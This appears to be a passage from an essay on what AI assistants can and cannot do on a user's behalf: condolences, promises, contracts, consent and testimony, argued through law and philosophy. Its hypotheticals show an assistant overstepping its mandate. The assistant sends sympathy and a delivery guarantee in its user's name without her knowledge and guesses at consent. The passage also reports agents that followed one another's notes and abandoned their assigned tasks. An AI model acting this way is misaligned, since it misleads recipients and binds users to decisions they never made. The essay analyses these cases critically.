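A larger gap is that the experiments mostly concern assistance. John had help with his wording. Alex had none of the work to do, but presumably still decided to thank a friend and pressed the button. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins came closer to full delegation in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. They told some of their 547 participants that AI had written a text without help or oversight from the man who sent it, and found that AI involvement made people trust the text and its sender less. But the text was an email or a social media post in favour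 of remote work, which people don't usually expect to be heartfelt. None of these experiments tested a condolence sent without the sender's knowledge. If recipients mainly want to know that someone thought of them, they would probably mind such a message more than anything John or Alex did.

### Cards, secretaries and envoys

People have long accepted condolences that the sender did not write. Companies were mass-producing Christmas and Valentine's cards by the late nineteenth century, and few people today discount a sympathy card because a stranger wrote the verse, as the Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) points out. The blog suggests that cards may once have felt artificial too, and that AI is just the latest in a long line of technologies for expressing care.

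Printed sympathy cards are good evidence that the words of a condolence need not be the sender's own. Someone who sends a card has still heard about the death, gone to a shop, chosen the card, signed it and found the address, and many senders add a line by hand. The verse is plainly printed, so the bereaved person does not credit the sender with writing it. An email that Nadia drafts with an AI assistant and reads before sending has much in common with a card. The main difference is that Tom cannot tell from the email that Nadia had help with the words.

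Secretaries are a harder comparison, because some of them remember the occasion as well as write the message. A manager may tell his secretary to send flowers whenever someone on the staff loses a relative. He has authorised each bouquet, so on Ludwig's account the flowers can count as coming from him. But they express a policy he adopted years ago, and an employee who believes he thought of her in particular is wrong. Khadpe and colleagues mention a manager who thanks his staff only when the personnel department reminds him, and expect many people to doubt his warmth even though he thanks them himself. An assistant that sends flowers on the same instructions is no worse than the secretary, but neither arrangement makes the manager look especially kind once the staff learn of it.

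The policy is less of a problem if the sender is an organisation. When a bank writes to a customer's widow, she does not assume that anyone there knew her husband. She would like a polite letter that tells her what to do about the account, and an AI system could write that.

Envoys seem to go further, since they take the sender's place at the funeral. A president who cannot attend may send a minister who never met the dead person, and the mourners usually accept this. But the minister gives up a day or more to be there, and everyone knows whom he represents. The choice of envoy also carries meaning, so sending a junior official may cause offence. And a country can attend only through a person, just as Boeing could apologise only through one. An automated email could contain every word of the minister's speech, but sending it would take no effort, so it would show very little about how much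 the government cared.

Customs may change, as they did with cards, and people will probably come to accept AI-written thanks and sympathy where a sender owes only courtesy. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, likewise see some value in rote apologies as rituals of politeness. But even if people accept these messages, the messages won't show what they used to. If forty assistants write to Tom within a minute of his announcement, he learns only that the senders have assistants.

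Worse, the recipient may learn that the apparent sender did not know about the death. Suppose Tom emails his team on a Friday to say that his father has died. Nadia is travelling and does not see the email, but her AI assistant replies as her: "I was so sorry to hear about your father." On Monday she asks Tom whether he had a good weekend.

Nadia had not heard that Tom's father had died, so she could not have been sorry, and she has not offered Tom any condolences. A president who sends an envoy knows who has died, and so does a person who buys a card. A manager with a standing order for flowers has at least decided that bereaved employees should receive something. Nadia had only told her assistant to keep things running smoothly. It would have served her better by making sure she saw Tom's email before Monday, so she could write two sentences to him herself.

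## Promises and contracts

If Nadia's AI assistant orders paper for the office, her company owes the supplier money, even if nobody there reads the order. Human agents have created debts for other people this way for centuries. A promise also creates an obligation, but it usually conveys a decision too. When Nadia tells Tom that he will have her comments by Monday, he learns from her that she has decided to write them. If her assistant makes the promise for her, it may create the obligation even though she hasn't decided to write anything.

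### How one person binds another

A human agent can make a contract for a principal, except in the few cases where the principal must act herself. The principal can also approve a contract after the agent has made it.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal has told the agent. Some of it is express, and the rest is implied, because nobody can spell out every step. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law textbook, gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, though the principal never mentioned it.

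*Apparent authority* comes from what the principal has led other people to believe. The American Law Institute requires the other party's belief to be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a company gives someone the title of sales manager and privately forbids him to offer discounts above 10 per cent. If he offers a customer 15 per cent, the customer can probably hold the company to it, because the company gave him the title and the customer could not have known about the limit.

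*Ratification* is approval after the event. A principal can ratify a contract by saying so, or by knowingly keeping the benefits. *Delegated Contract Formation* (Lindley, 2025) treats the approval as effective from the date of the original agreement. Lindley argues that without authority or ratification no contract was formed, and the other party's agreement amounts to an offer that the principal may still accept while it remains open.

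Under the Institute's rule on estoppel, a principal who never authorised or ratified a transaction can still be liable to anyone who reasonably acts on the belief that it is hers. This applies if she carelessly let others believe it, or if she knows about the mistake and does not take reasonable steps to correct it. A principal who notices a strange email in her sent folder therefore has a legal reason to deal with it quickly.

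### Why software is not a legal agent

Companies that sell AI systems often call them agents, but these systems are not agents in law. The Institute's definition of agency requires loyalty and control, and also two persons who agree that one will act for the other. Software cannot agree to anything, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, wrote an article on the subject in 2026. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards an AI agent as an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, however independently it operates.

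A company that supplies the software can still be an agent, because a company is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

A principal can recover compensation from a human agent but not from software. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agent who is authorized to spend $100 on sending a document but spends $150 owes the principal $50. A real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, could not repay any of it. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control AI agents as they control human ones, because AI agents work at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

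DeMott thinks apparent authority could still protect people who deal with AI agents, since those people cannot see the software's instructions. Mik is less sure, because apparent authority presupposes that the customer perceives two parties, a principal and someone acting for it, and a customer who talks to a shop's bot may perceive only the shop. Mik adds that if the software is a tool, its user is liable even without agency law.

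Both of Mik's points apply to an email that an assistant sends under Nadia's name, because the recipient thinks Nadia wrote it. But calling the assistant a tool does not determine how far her company is liable. If the assistant offered a client a ten-year licence for one dollar, the company would reply that no sensible client could have taken the offer seriously. A court would then have to consider what the client could reasonably believe, much as it does with apparent authority.

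### Contracts that no human reviewed

American legislators dealt with automated contracts long before language models could write emails. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means used to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. Despite the name, the drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

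Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its stock data fall within preset limits, and a supplier's computer confirms the order. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

The drafters hold that a contract can form even though nobody intended that particular order, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is convincing for the carmaker, where someone chose the limits, but less so for Nadia, who told her assistant to keep things running smoothly without specifying a price or a quantity. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day produce autonomous programs, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

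Section 14 allows a contract to form, but ordinary contract law still determines whether one has formed and what its terms are. The Act covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it has no bearing on whether Nadia has promised to come to a friend's birthday party.

The Act also protects people better from their own mistakes than from their software's. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated site that gives her no chance to correct the error. Under section 10 she can undo the order if she tells the seller promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. If Nadia's assistant orders 1,000 by mistake, she cannot use this rule and has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is most likely to help if the seller had reason to notice the error.

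### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about a chatbot's words, did not enforce a contract made by the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it as a small-claims case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within a week, but did not get the refund.

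Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's misleading answer. Air Canada also cited its contract terms in its defence but never gave the tribunal a copy.

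Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada would have paid the same $650.88 if it had honoured the chatbot's answer. But because the decision depends on the airline's carelessness and Moffatt's reliance on the answer, a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have won, and so might one whose customer had noticed the error before booking.

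*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) is a better example of a contract between machines. Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange could not cancel trades that algorithms had made, even though no human had authorised or foreseen them. According to Blycha and colleagues, the one dissenting judge considered it a legal fiction to attribute a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it acts. They think this objection becomes stronger as systems learn and change.

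More recent decisions have begun to address assistants that act for individual users. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that a US appeals court held users responsible when they direct an AI agent to enter a password-protected website. The ruling concerns access to websites, so it does not establish that users are bound by what their agents agree to once inside.

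### Accepting terms of service

Agents often agree to a service's terms. Kadaboina (2026) points out in *Anumati* that under section 14 these terms can bind a user who has never heard of them. Services also change their terms, and agents may keep using a service without processing the new version. People who accept terms themselves at least know that they are accepting something, even if they don't read carefully. In a system Kadaboina once built to record acceptances at a consumer technology company, the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

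The rules for human agents would give users some protection. Open Casebook gives a hypothetical example in which Paul sends Adam to buy first editions of gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause sending any claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement for Paul, but this one does not bind Paul, because an instruction to buy books does not include permission to give up unrelated rights.

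Suppose Nadia's assistant signs her up for a $15 transcription service. The service's refund rules would bind her, as a normal part of buying it, but a clause that lets the service sell recordings of her meetings might not. By analogy with Paul's case, she could object that she never authorised anything of the kind. The service could reply that the assistant is her tool, so its click counts as hers, and that people who click "I agree" are usually bound by terms they had a chance to read. It is unclear who would win.

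Kadaboina proposes that agents record how they interpret each clause. Before each action, they would also record which clause applies and why they are going ahead, refusing or referring the matter to someone else. Nadia could then find out what her assistant had accepted and cancel the service if she disliked it. But the record would not show that she had agreed, and it would rely on the assistant's own account of what it understood.

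### Promising without knowing it

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and their accounts give different results when the promiser does not know about the promise.

T. M. Scanlon defends a version of the view that a promise gives someone assurance by communicating an intention. If Nadia deliberately leads Tom to expect her comments on Monday, knowing that he wants to be sure of them, she must send them unless he releases her. If her assistant picks Monday by itself, it does not communicate any intention of hers, so she has not promised. But she does not have to know about every message. If she has decided to return any colleague's document within a week and has told the assistant to say so, its email to Tom communicates her actual intention.

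Neil MacCormick based the obligation on reliance instead, arguing that it is wrong to encourage someone to depend on you and then let him down. Nadia never encouraged Tom to count on Monday in particular, but she let an assistant answer her email, knowing that people would rely on the answers. So on this account she can owe Tom something without knowing it. How much she owes depends on what he has done in response to the email. If he has turned away another reviewer, she should review his work or find someone who will. If she corrects the email before he has acted on it, an explanation may be enough.

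Critics object that ordinary promises bind even before anyone relies on them. This objection is a serious problem for reliance as a theory of all promises, but the theory seems about right for an email that Nadia never saw.

David Owens and Seana Shiffrin think that a promise transfers authority over a choice. If Nadia promises Tom that she will spend her weekend on his document, he gains the authority to decide whether she does. People can transfer other rights through someone else, as when an estate agent with the necessary powers sells a house while its owner is asleep. If authority over a weekend can be transferred in the same way, a promise Nadia does not know about can bind her, provided she gave the assistant the power to make promises of that kind. If she did not, Tom gains no authority from the email, however much he relied on it.

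Only some promises can be delegated the way the sale of a house can. Managers let their secretaries agree to deadlines because the other party mainly wants the work done by a certain day. But nobody can promise on another person's behalf that she will stop drinking, even with a power of attorney over everything she owns, because that promise is worth having only if she has resolved to stop.

### A guarantee for Friday

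The legal and moral answers can differ for a single email. Suppose Nadia's job includes agreeing delivery dates with clients. She has authorised her assistant to accept meetings and spend up to $200 of her company's money, and has told it to ask before doing anything else.

At nine on Wednesday morning, while Nadia is in a workshop, her client Priya emails her. Priya needs a payroll add-on by Friday and will pay $500 for it if Nadia guarantees delivery. Otherwise, Priya will hire an outside firm to run that week's payroll. The firm is holding a place for her at $900 until noon, when the price rises to $1,500.

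The assistant may arrange a call with Priya. If the add-on requires a $180 licence from another supplier, the assistant may buy it, and the company will owe $180. If the assistant pays $260, the supplier can probably keep the money, because it had no way of knowing about the $200 limit, and the company loses the extra $60.

Guaranteeing delivery is outside the assistant's mandate because it is neither a meeting nor a purchase, and no reasonable person would think it necessary for either. The spending limit does not apply, since Priya is offering to pay the company. But suppose the assistant replies as Nadia at ten o'clock, "Yes, guaranteed for Friday." Priya gives up her place at noon. The add-on is late, so on Friday she pays the payroll firm $1,500.

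A court would probably hold the company to the guarantee, because Priya received a clear answer from the address of someone whose job is to agree delivery dates. Damages for breach of contract would put her where she would have been if the company had delivered. She would have spent $500, but she has spent $1,500, so the company would owe her $1,000 (assuming she has not paid for the add-on). If the court found negligent misrepresentation but no contract, it would consider what would have happened without the false answer. Priya would have kept her place and spent $900, so the company would owe her $600.

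Whether Nadia herself has given her word is a separate matter, and on the reliance account it depends on when she finds the email.

| | Nadia withdraws the guarantee at 11:00 | Nadia finds the email at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law, if the email binds the company | The company owes delivery, or $400 because Priya must pay $900 instead of $500 | The company owes delivery, or $1,000 |
| Promise as communicated intention | No promise | No promise |
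| Promise as invited reliance | Priya keeps her place, so there is no loss to prevent | Nadia should see that Priya gets the add-on or does not lose the $600 |
| Promise as transferred authority | No promise, because the assistant lacked the power to make one | No promise, for the same reason |

Nadia still has duties in the cases marked "no promise" in the table. She should correct a false impression as soon as she knows about it, and she bears some responsibility for harm caused by an assistant she set up. The company should also honour its contracts. But if Priya accused Nadia of breaking her word, Nadia could fairly reply that she had never given it.

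The assistant could have avoided all this by answering truthfully:

> This is Nadia's AI assistant. I can't guarantee delivery by Friday, and Nadia hasn't seen your message yet. She is free at 11:30, so I have booked you a call with her then. Please don't give up your place with the payroll firm because of this email.

The assistant is authorised to book the call. If the project plan lists Friday as the target date, and Nadia allows clients to know this, the assistant could also tell the client. As in the reply to Tom's complaint, it should not describe her state of mind, such as by saying she is confident about Friday, or make a promise she has not authorised, such as an answer by noon.

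### How much to authorise in advance

Nadia could spare Priya the wait by letting the assistant guarantee dates itself. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their users. Within a mandate the user has approved, an agent could do extensive work and direct other agents without constant supervision, but it would refer any commitment beyond that mandate to the user.

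Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, worries mainly about groups of agents, which can develop shared commitments and goals that no user gave them. He cites reports from OpenAI and outside investigators about agents that left notes for one another in shared files. Other agents with separate assignments followed the notes, joined collective projects and abandoned their own tasks. Sunehag fears that household devices could similarly pass requests to one another until they were serving purposes nobody had authorised.

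Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, emphasise what people lose when they cannot delegate. They argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent, because the agent exercises the user's entitlement rather than one of its own. Agents could negotiate terms, challenge unfair charges and manage subscriptions for people who cannot afford a lawyer or a personal assistant. This argument supports access to services, not a general power to commit the user, but it does favour wider standing mandates, since an agent that negotiates is much less useful if its user has to approve every result.

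The two positions are compatible. Sunehag allows broad mandates as long as users approve them, and Pattison and colleagues expect agents to stay within the scope users set. A broad mandate is reasonable for routine contracts if software can check its limits, such as a price, a type of purchase or a latest date. The limits need careful wording. If Nadia's $200 limit applies to each purchase, an assistant that makes thirty purchases in a day can spend $6,000. A limit also does not guarantee a good price. Riedl and Desai describe an agent with a $500 limit that pays $450 for something sold elsewhere for $425, because the agent's supplier has a deal with the more expensive seller.

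Limits of this kind do not help when a promise matters because of who makes it. Suppose the directors are about to cancel Tom's project, and he asks Nadia to promise to speak up for it at Thursday's meeting. Her assistant can check that she is free and add the meeting to her calendar. But even if she had told it to agree to whatever Tom asked, he could not tell from its "yes" whether she had decided to speak up.

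## Consent

Consent frees someone else from a duty, whereas a promise puts a duty on the person who makes it. Tom wrongs Nadia if he takes her camera home for the weekend, unless she has told him he may borrow it. *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019) calls consent a moral power, because a person who gives it changes what other people may do to her or her belongings.

An act can be permissible without consent. Keiser (2022) says in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that someone may take a car without its owner's consent to drive a sick child to hospital, even if this wrongs the owner. Consent also doesn't remove every objection to an act. Nadia can permit Tom to take her camera, but she can't permit him to photograph his neighbours through their windows.

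### What a person does when she consents

Philosophers disagree about how a person uses this power. On the *attitudinal* view, consent is a state of mind. Heidi Hurd takes it to be an intention that the other person do the thing, and Larry Alexander takes it to be a decision that one has no complaint about it. Saying yes is then only evidence of consent. On the *performative* view, consent is an act of communication intended to make the other person recognise that they have permission. *Hybrid* views require both the state of mind and the communication.

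Suppose Tom emails to ask for the camera, and Nadia's AI assistant answers "Yes, of course" in her name. If she told it to say yes, she has consented on all three views, though on the attitudinal view she had already consented before the reply went out. The same is probably true if she once told it that colleagues may borrow her equipment. But if the assistant guessed, even correctly, she has not consented on any of these views, because she has neither decided nor communicated anything.

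An assistant's guess that someone consents is more likely to be correct on one version of the attitudinal view. Keiser supposes, purely as an illustration, that a person consents to whatever she is not opposed to. Nadia may then have consented before Tom asked, and the assistant merely reported her consent. This condition seems too easy to satisfy, since there are many things Nadia does not oppose only because she has never thought about them.

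Bolinger objects that, on all three views, the person who receives consent risks wronging the person who gives it, however careful they are. Suppose Arnold asks a surgeon, Beth, for an operation that would improve his life but is not necessary. He could sign the form and ask her to go ahead without having the required state of mind, and Beth cannot see whether he has it. Because she risks seriously wronging him, she might reasonably refuse, and Arnold would then not get an operation he wants. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent must normally be enough, even when the person did not mean it. Someone who tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow the car, and where to find the key, cannot complain afterwards that she was not thinking about what she said.

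Bolinger limits which behaviour counts as consent, so not every assistant can consent for its user. The consenter must be responsible for the behaviour, people in the community must generally know that it signals consent, and anyone who does not want to consent must be able to avoid it without much difficulty or loss. In a case that fails these conditions, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but because of a mix-up she never did. The doctor has excellent reason to believe the nurse and is not to blame for operating, but still wrongs the patient and owes her compensation.

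When the assistant guesses, Tom is in roughly the doctor's position. Giving software access to an inbox is not a recognised way of agreeing to whatever it writes. So Tom is blameless when he takes the camera, but he does not have Nadia's permission. If she knew the assistant was agreeing to such requests and let it continue, she would share responsibility for his mistake.

Keiser thinks neither side of the dispute is right in every case, because states of mind and behaviour can each create permissions, depending on the context. If so, an assistant's "yes" might be enough to permit someone to use a camera, but not to permit something more intimate.

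### Predicting a yes

An assistant that knew Nadia well might guess correctly nearly every time whether she would consent. Suppose an organisation uses a program that predicts people's consent with 95 per cent accuracy, instead of asking them. Out of 1,000 people, it will wrongly treat about 50 as consenting or refusing. The predictions for the other 950 will be correct, but the organisation won't have asked those people either.

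The accuracy figure also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. If 950 of the 1,000 people would agree, a program that always answers yes is right 95 per cent of the time. It is wrong about all 50 people who would have refused, and those are the people who most need to be asked.

It is harder to say what the 950 have lost. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers why it should matter that someone *would* have consented when they never did. He separates two things that people value in autonomy, non-alienation (roughly, living by one's own values) and sovereignty (having the final say). A correct prediction can help with the first, but it takes the final say away from the person. The philosopher Richard Healey similarly argues that it matters to us that other people recognise our power of consent and let it guide them. A surgeon who could have asked a patient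 but relied on a prediction wrongs her, even if she would have agreed.

Predictions of this kind are often much less accurate than 95 per cent. *PrivacySIM* (2026) gave language models profiles of real people and had them predict each person's answers to questions about privacy. The best model was right 40.4 per cent of the time. Predicting the most common answer to each question worked better. On questions about permissions for AI agents, this simple method was right 54 per cent of the time, against about 43 per cent for the model. The comparison somewhat favours the simple method, which drew on participants' real answers when the model did not. But it suggests that the best available guess about Nadia may be based mostly on other people's answers.

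### Sexual relations

The law is strictest about consent to sex. Under the English Mental Capacity Act, nobody may consent to sex for an adult who lacks capacity. Under Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), nobody's consent can be given through another person's words or conduct. The Code defines consent as the complainant's "voluntary agreement" to the activity in question. That agreement must be present at the time of the activity, and the person may withdraw it partway through.

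The Canadian law firm Mass Tsang describes two Supreme Court decisions that rule out other ways of establishing consent. In *R v JA* (2011), the court held that nobody can consent in advance to sexual activity while they are unconscious. Under *R v Barton* (2019), an accused person must have taken steps to find out whether the other person consented, and inferences from an earlier relationship are not enough.

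An AI proxy almost certainly cannot consent for the complainant, because the Code's definition of consent requires the complainant's own agreement. A defendant might argue that software is not "a person other than the complainant" and so falls outside the rule, but the Code's list of cases without consent is not exhaustive.

Even an assistant that only delivers messages cannot convey consent in this domain. If Nadia has it tell Daniel in the afternoon that she would like to spend the night with him, he learns what she wanted that afternoon but still has to find out what she wants that night. A prediction from her past messages would be even weaker evidence, because the court in *Barton* rejected that kind of inference.

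### Medical treatment

Medical consent is easier to delegate. LSU Law's *Proxy Consent*, a guide to American law, says that competent people who have the right to consent to treatment may delegate that right to someone else, who must be a legally and medically competent adult. An AI system therefore cannot hold the right, but it can advise the person who does.

Most of the debate about such advice concerns patients who cannot decide and have left no instructions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for deciding on their behalf. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and *best interests* means choosing what most promotes the patient's overall well-being. Substituted judgment is difficult, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that estranged relatives,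 friends and court-appointed surrogates often predict a patient's preferences no better than chance, whereas algorithms that predict preferences for advertisers are sometimes more than 95 per cent accurate.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Critics replied that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values rather than what other people of her age and religion want.

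In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. This would be a language model trained further on data about the individual patient, such as her social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and proposes a different AI tool. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proponents answer every published critique they know of. They grant that some of the concerns have weight but deny that these are reasons not to develop the P4.

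There is a good case for using a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) when the patient is unconscious and the decision cannot wait. She cannot decide for herself, so the most anyone can do is act in line with her values, and without a P4 a relative or doctor would have to guess what she would want. The P4's prediction might still be wrong. A healthy woman who writes online that she would rather die than use a wheelchair may be joking, and people who become disabled often change their minds. Even when the prediction is right, the patient has not consented. The permission comes from the surrogate or the law, and the prediction only informs the decision.

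None of this supports using a P4 on a patient who can answer. If she will wake up in the morning and the treatment can wait until then, the doctors should wait and ask her. A better use of the technology would be to help people think through and record their wishes while they still can.

An AI system may also work for the clinician, explaining an operation to the patient and recording her answer. Here the patient consents for herself, so delegation cannot make her consent void, as it might if the system answered for her. But her consent may still not be good enough. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) lists how informed, free and competent a person must be among the main questions in the field. An AI system might inform patients better than a busy surgeon does, since it can answer the same question repeatedly in the patient's own language.

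But the system can also cause a mix-up like the nurse's. Suppose a singer tells it that she agrees to an operation on her thyroid as long as it doesn't endanger her voice, and the system tells the surgeon that she consents. The surgeon may have no reason to doubt the report, but the singer has not agreed to the operation he is about to perform. A full transcript would protect her better than a nurse's memory, if the surgeon read it. He should also ask her, before the anaesthetic, what she thinks the operation involves and whether anything about it worries her.

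### Personal data

European data protection law allows people to consent for themselves in advance, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific, informed and tied to particular purposes and organisations, as iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals* explains. Websites therefore show each visitor a banner asking about cookies, the small files that many of them use for tracking. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, these banners cause "consent fatigue" and mislead people into giving up their data.

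In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88b to the GDPR. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it would have required websites to let people give or decline consent automatically, such as through a browser setting, and to respect their choices once technical standards were ready. *Privacy Signals A Simple Guide* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, supports the idea because people now have to defend their privacy separately on each site's consent banner.

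Business groups opposed the Commission's proposal for automated consent signals. In a joint statement published by the Polish employers' organisation Lewiatan (2026), they accept that an automated signal may work for refusing every website at once, but doubt that it can give valid consent, because consent has to concern a particular service. The privacy group noyb points out that the Commission intended to let people consent separately to each website and purpose.

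The businesses are right about a single switch that accepts everything, because consent has to specify who may do what. A refusal can be general, since the answer is no anyway without consent. But software could convey that a particular newspaper may count Nadia's visits and may not pass the data to advertisers. That answer names an organisation and a purpose, and if she understood both when she chose the setting, it is more specific and better informed than most clicks on a banner.

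The proposal may not survive. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that removes Article 88b. Under that position, websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for six listed purposes, and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a month earlier, nineteen groups had called for the article's return, with signals that bind each organisation for each purpose. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October.

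The GDPR already lets people object by automated means to some uses of their data. California will require the major browsers to offer a built-in opt-out signal by 1 January 2027. Both rules concern refusals, which are easier to delegate than consent.

### Routine permissions

Sharing a calendar requires less care. If Nadia has told her assistant that colleagues may see when she is free, and Tom asks, the assistant can give him access without telling her because she has already made the decision. She can reverse it later, but Tom will still know what he has read, so it would be wise to share only the times and not an entry that says "fertility clinic".

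Prediction is also more acceptable here. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tries to predict whether a user would let an AI agent have a piece of data, using her earlier decisions and those of people who decide similarly. Its participants' decisions were fairly consistent, which makes such predictions feasible. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compares language models' decisions with the majority view and with each user's own choices. Only the second comparison matters for consent, because Nadia's colleagues don't decide who sees her calendar.

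*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that users care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. If Nadia has agreed to let the assistant guess about such requests, and can see and reverse what it shares, a wrong guess will rarely do her much harm.

### The case for standing instructions

People often consent online without reading what they are agreeing to. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) that cookie banners have produced habit instead of informed consent. On Bolinger's account, a habitual click may still count as consent, but it is poor evidence of what the person wants.

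Suppose instead that Nadia spends ten minutes giving her assistant instructions. Medical researchers may use her health data if they remove her name, insurers may not have it at all, and the assistant must ask her about anything involving photographs of her children. The assistant then reads every request in full, which she would never do, and applies her instructions. Its answers reflect her wishes better than two hundred hurried clicks would. Pattison and colleagues' argument about access to services also applies here, since a website that would have to accept her answer has less reason to refuse the same answer from her assistant.

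This is a strong argument for letting software apply decisions that a person has already made. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns software that acts inside people's online accounts, says the user should know which system she is authorising, what data it exposes, how long its access lasts and which actions require separate confirmation. It adds that permission for one task should not extend to others.

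The scope of consent is harder to settle when a request falls at the edge of an instruction. Suppose a drug company asks for Nadia's genome, without her name, to develop a commercial product. Its staff are medical researchers, but a genome can identify a person without a name attached, and it reveals facts about her sister. If the assistant decides that "medical researchers" covers the company, it is predicting what Nadia would say, so it should ask her. But if it asks about every doubtful case, she will start clicking through its questions too. Jenkins and colleagues say the threshold for asking remains an open question.

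### Withdrawing consent across a chain of agents

People can usually withdraw consent, and the GDPR gives them the right to do so at any time. Withdrawal is simple when one person has lent another a camera, but harder when AI agents pass data to one another.

Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares its user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries somewhere else, but the first restaurant already has the address. Similarly, a user may revoke her consent partway through a task while another agent further down the chain continues as though it still had her permission.

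*Delegation Rights* argues that revocation should cancel the software's credentials, stop pending actions, and trigger any applicable duties to delete data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys technical methods that could help, including two systems called CAPMAS and VERA. CAPMAS uses digital tokens whose limits can tighten as they pass from agent to agent. VERA keeps a map of who has authorised whom. When someone withdraws an authorisation, an agent further down the chain keeps its access only if it still has permission through an independent route.

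That rule works for a shared service but can fail for personal data. Suppose Nadia and Daniel each authorise a travel agent's AI system, which passes their details to a hotel's system. If Nadia withdraws her permission, the hotel's system should keep working for Daniel. But his permission doesn't justify keeping her passport number, so the map has to record whose data each permission covers.

Receiving consent does not by itself give someone the power to pass it on, and no revocation system will fix the mistake of assuming that it does. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes consent, which gives someone a permission, from authorisation, which transfers a power to act for the principal. If Nadia lets Tom borrow her camera, he may not lend it to Priya, because Nadia has not given him the power to permit others to use it. Likewise, a hotel that may hold Nadia's passport number for a booking cannot consent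 on her behalf to sharing it with a car-hire firm. If the firm's system requests the number from the hotel's system, the request must go to Nadia, or to an assistant whose instructions from her already cover it.

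## Testimony, accountability statements and forgiveness

Suppose Nadia sees one guest hit another in a hotel lobby and tells her AI assistant what happened. The assistant could repeat her account to a court word for word, but the court would still want to hear from Nadia herself. A lawyer will ask how far away she was standing and whether she saw the first blow, and the assistant could answer only from what she thought to mention.

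A witness has to be the person who saw the event. Only the person who made a bad decision can give a first-hand account of why she made it, and normally only the person who suffered a wrong can forgive it. People also expect to be able to question the speaker, and this *answerability* matters more for testimony and accounts of failure than for forgiveness.

### Speaking before sentence

In 1952 a federal court in Massachusetts convicted Theodore Green of armed bank robbery. Before sentencing him, the judge asked, "Did you want to say something?" Green's lawyer responded by asking for leniency, and the judge sent Green to prison for 25 years. Seven years later Green argued that the sentence was illegal because the judge had never invited Green himself to speak.

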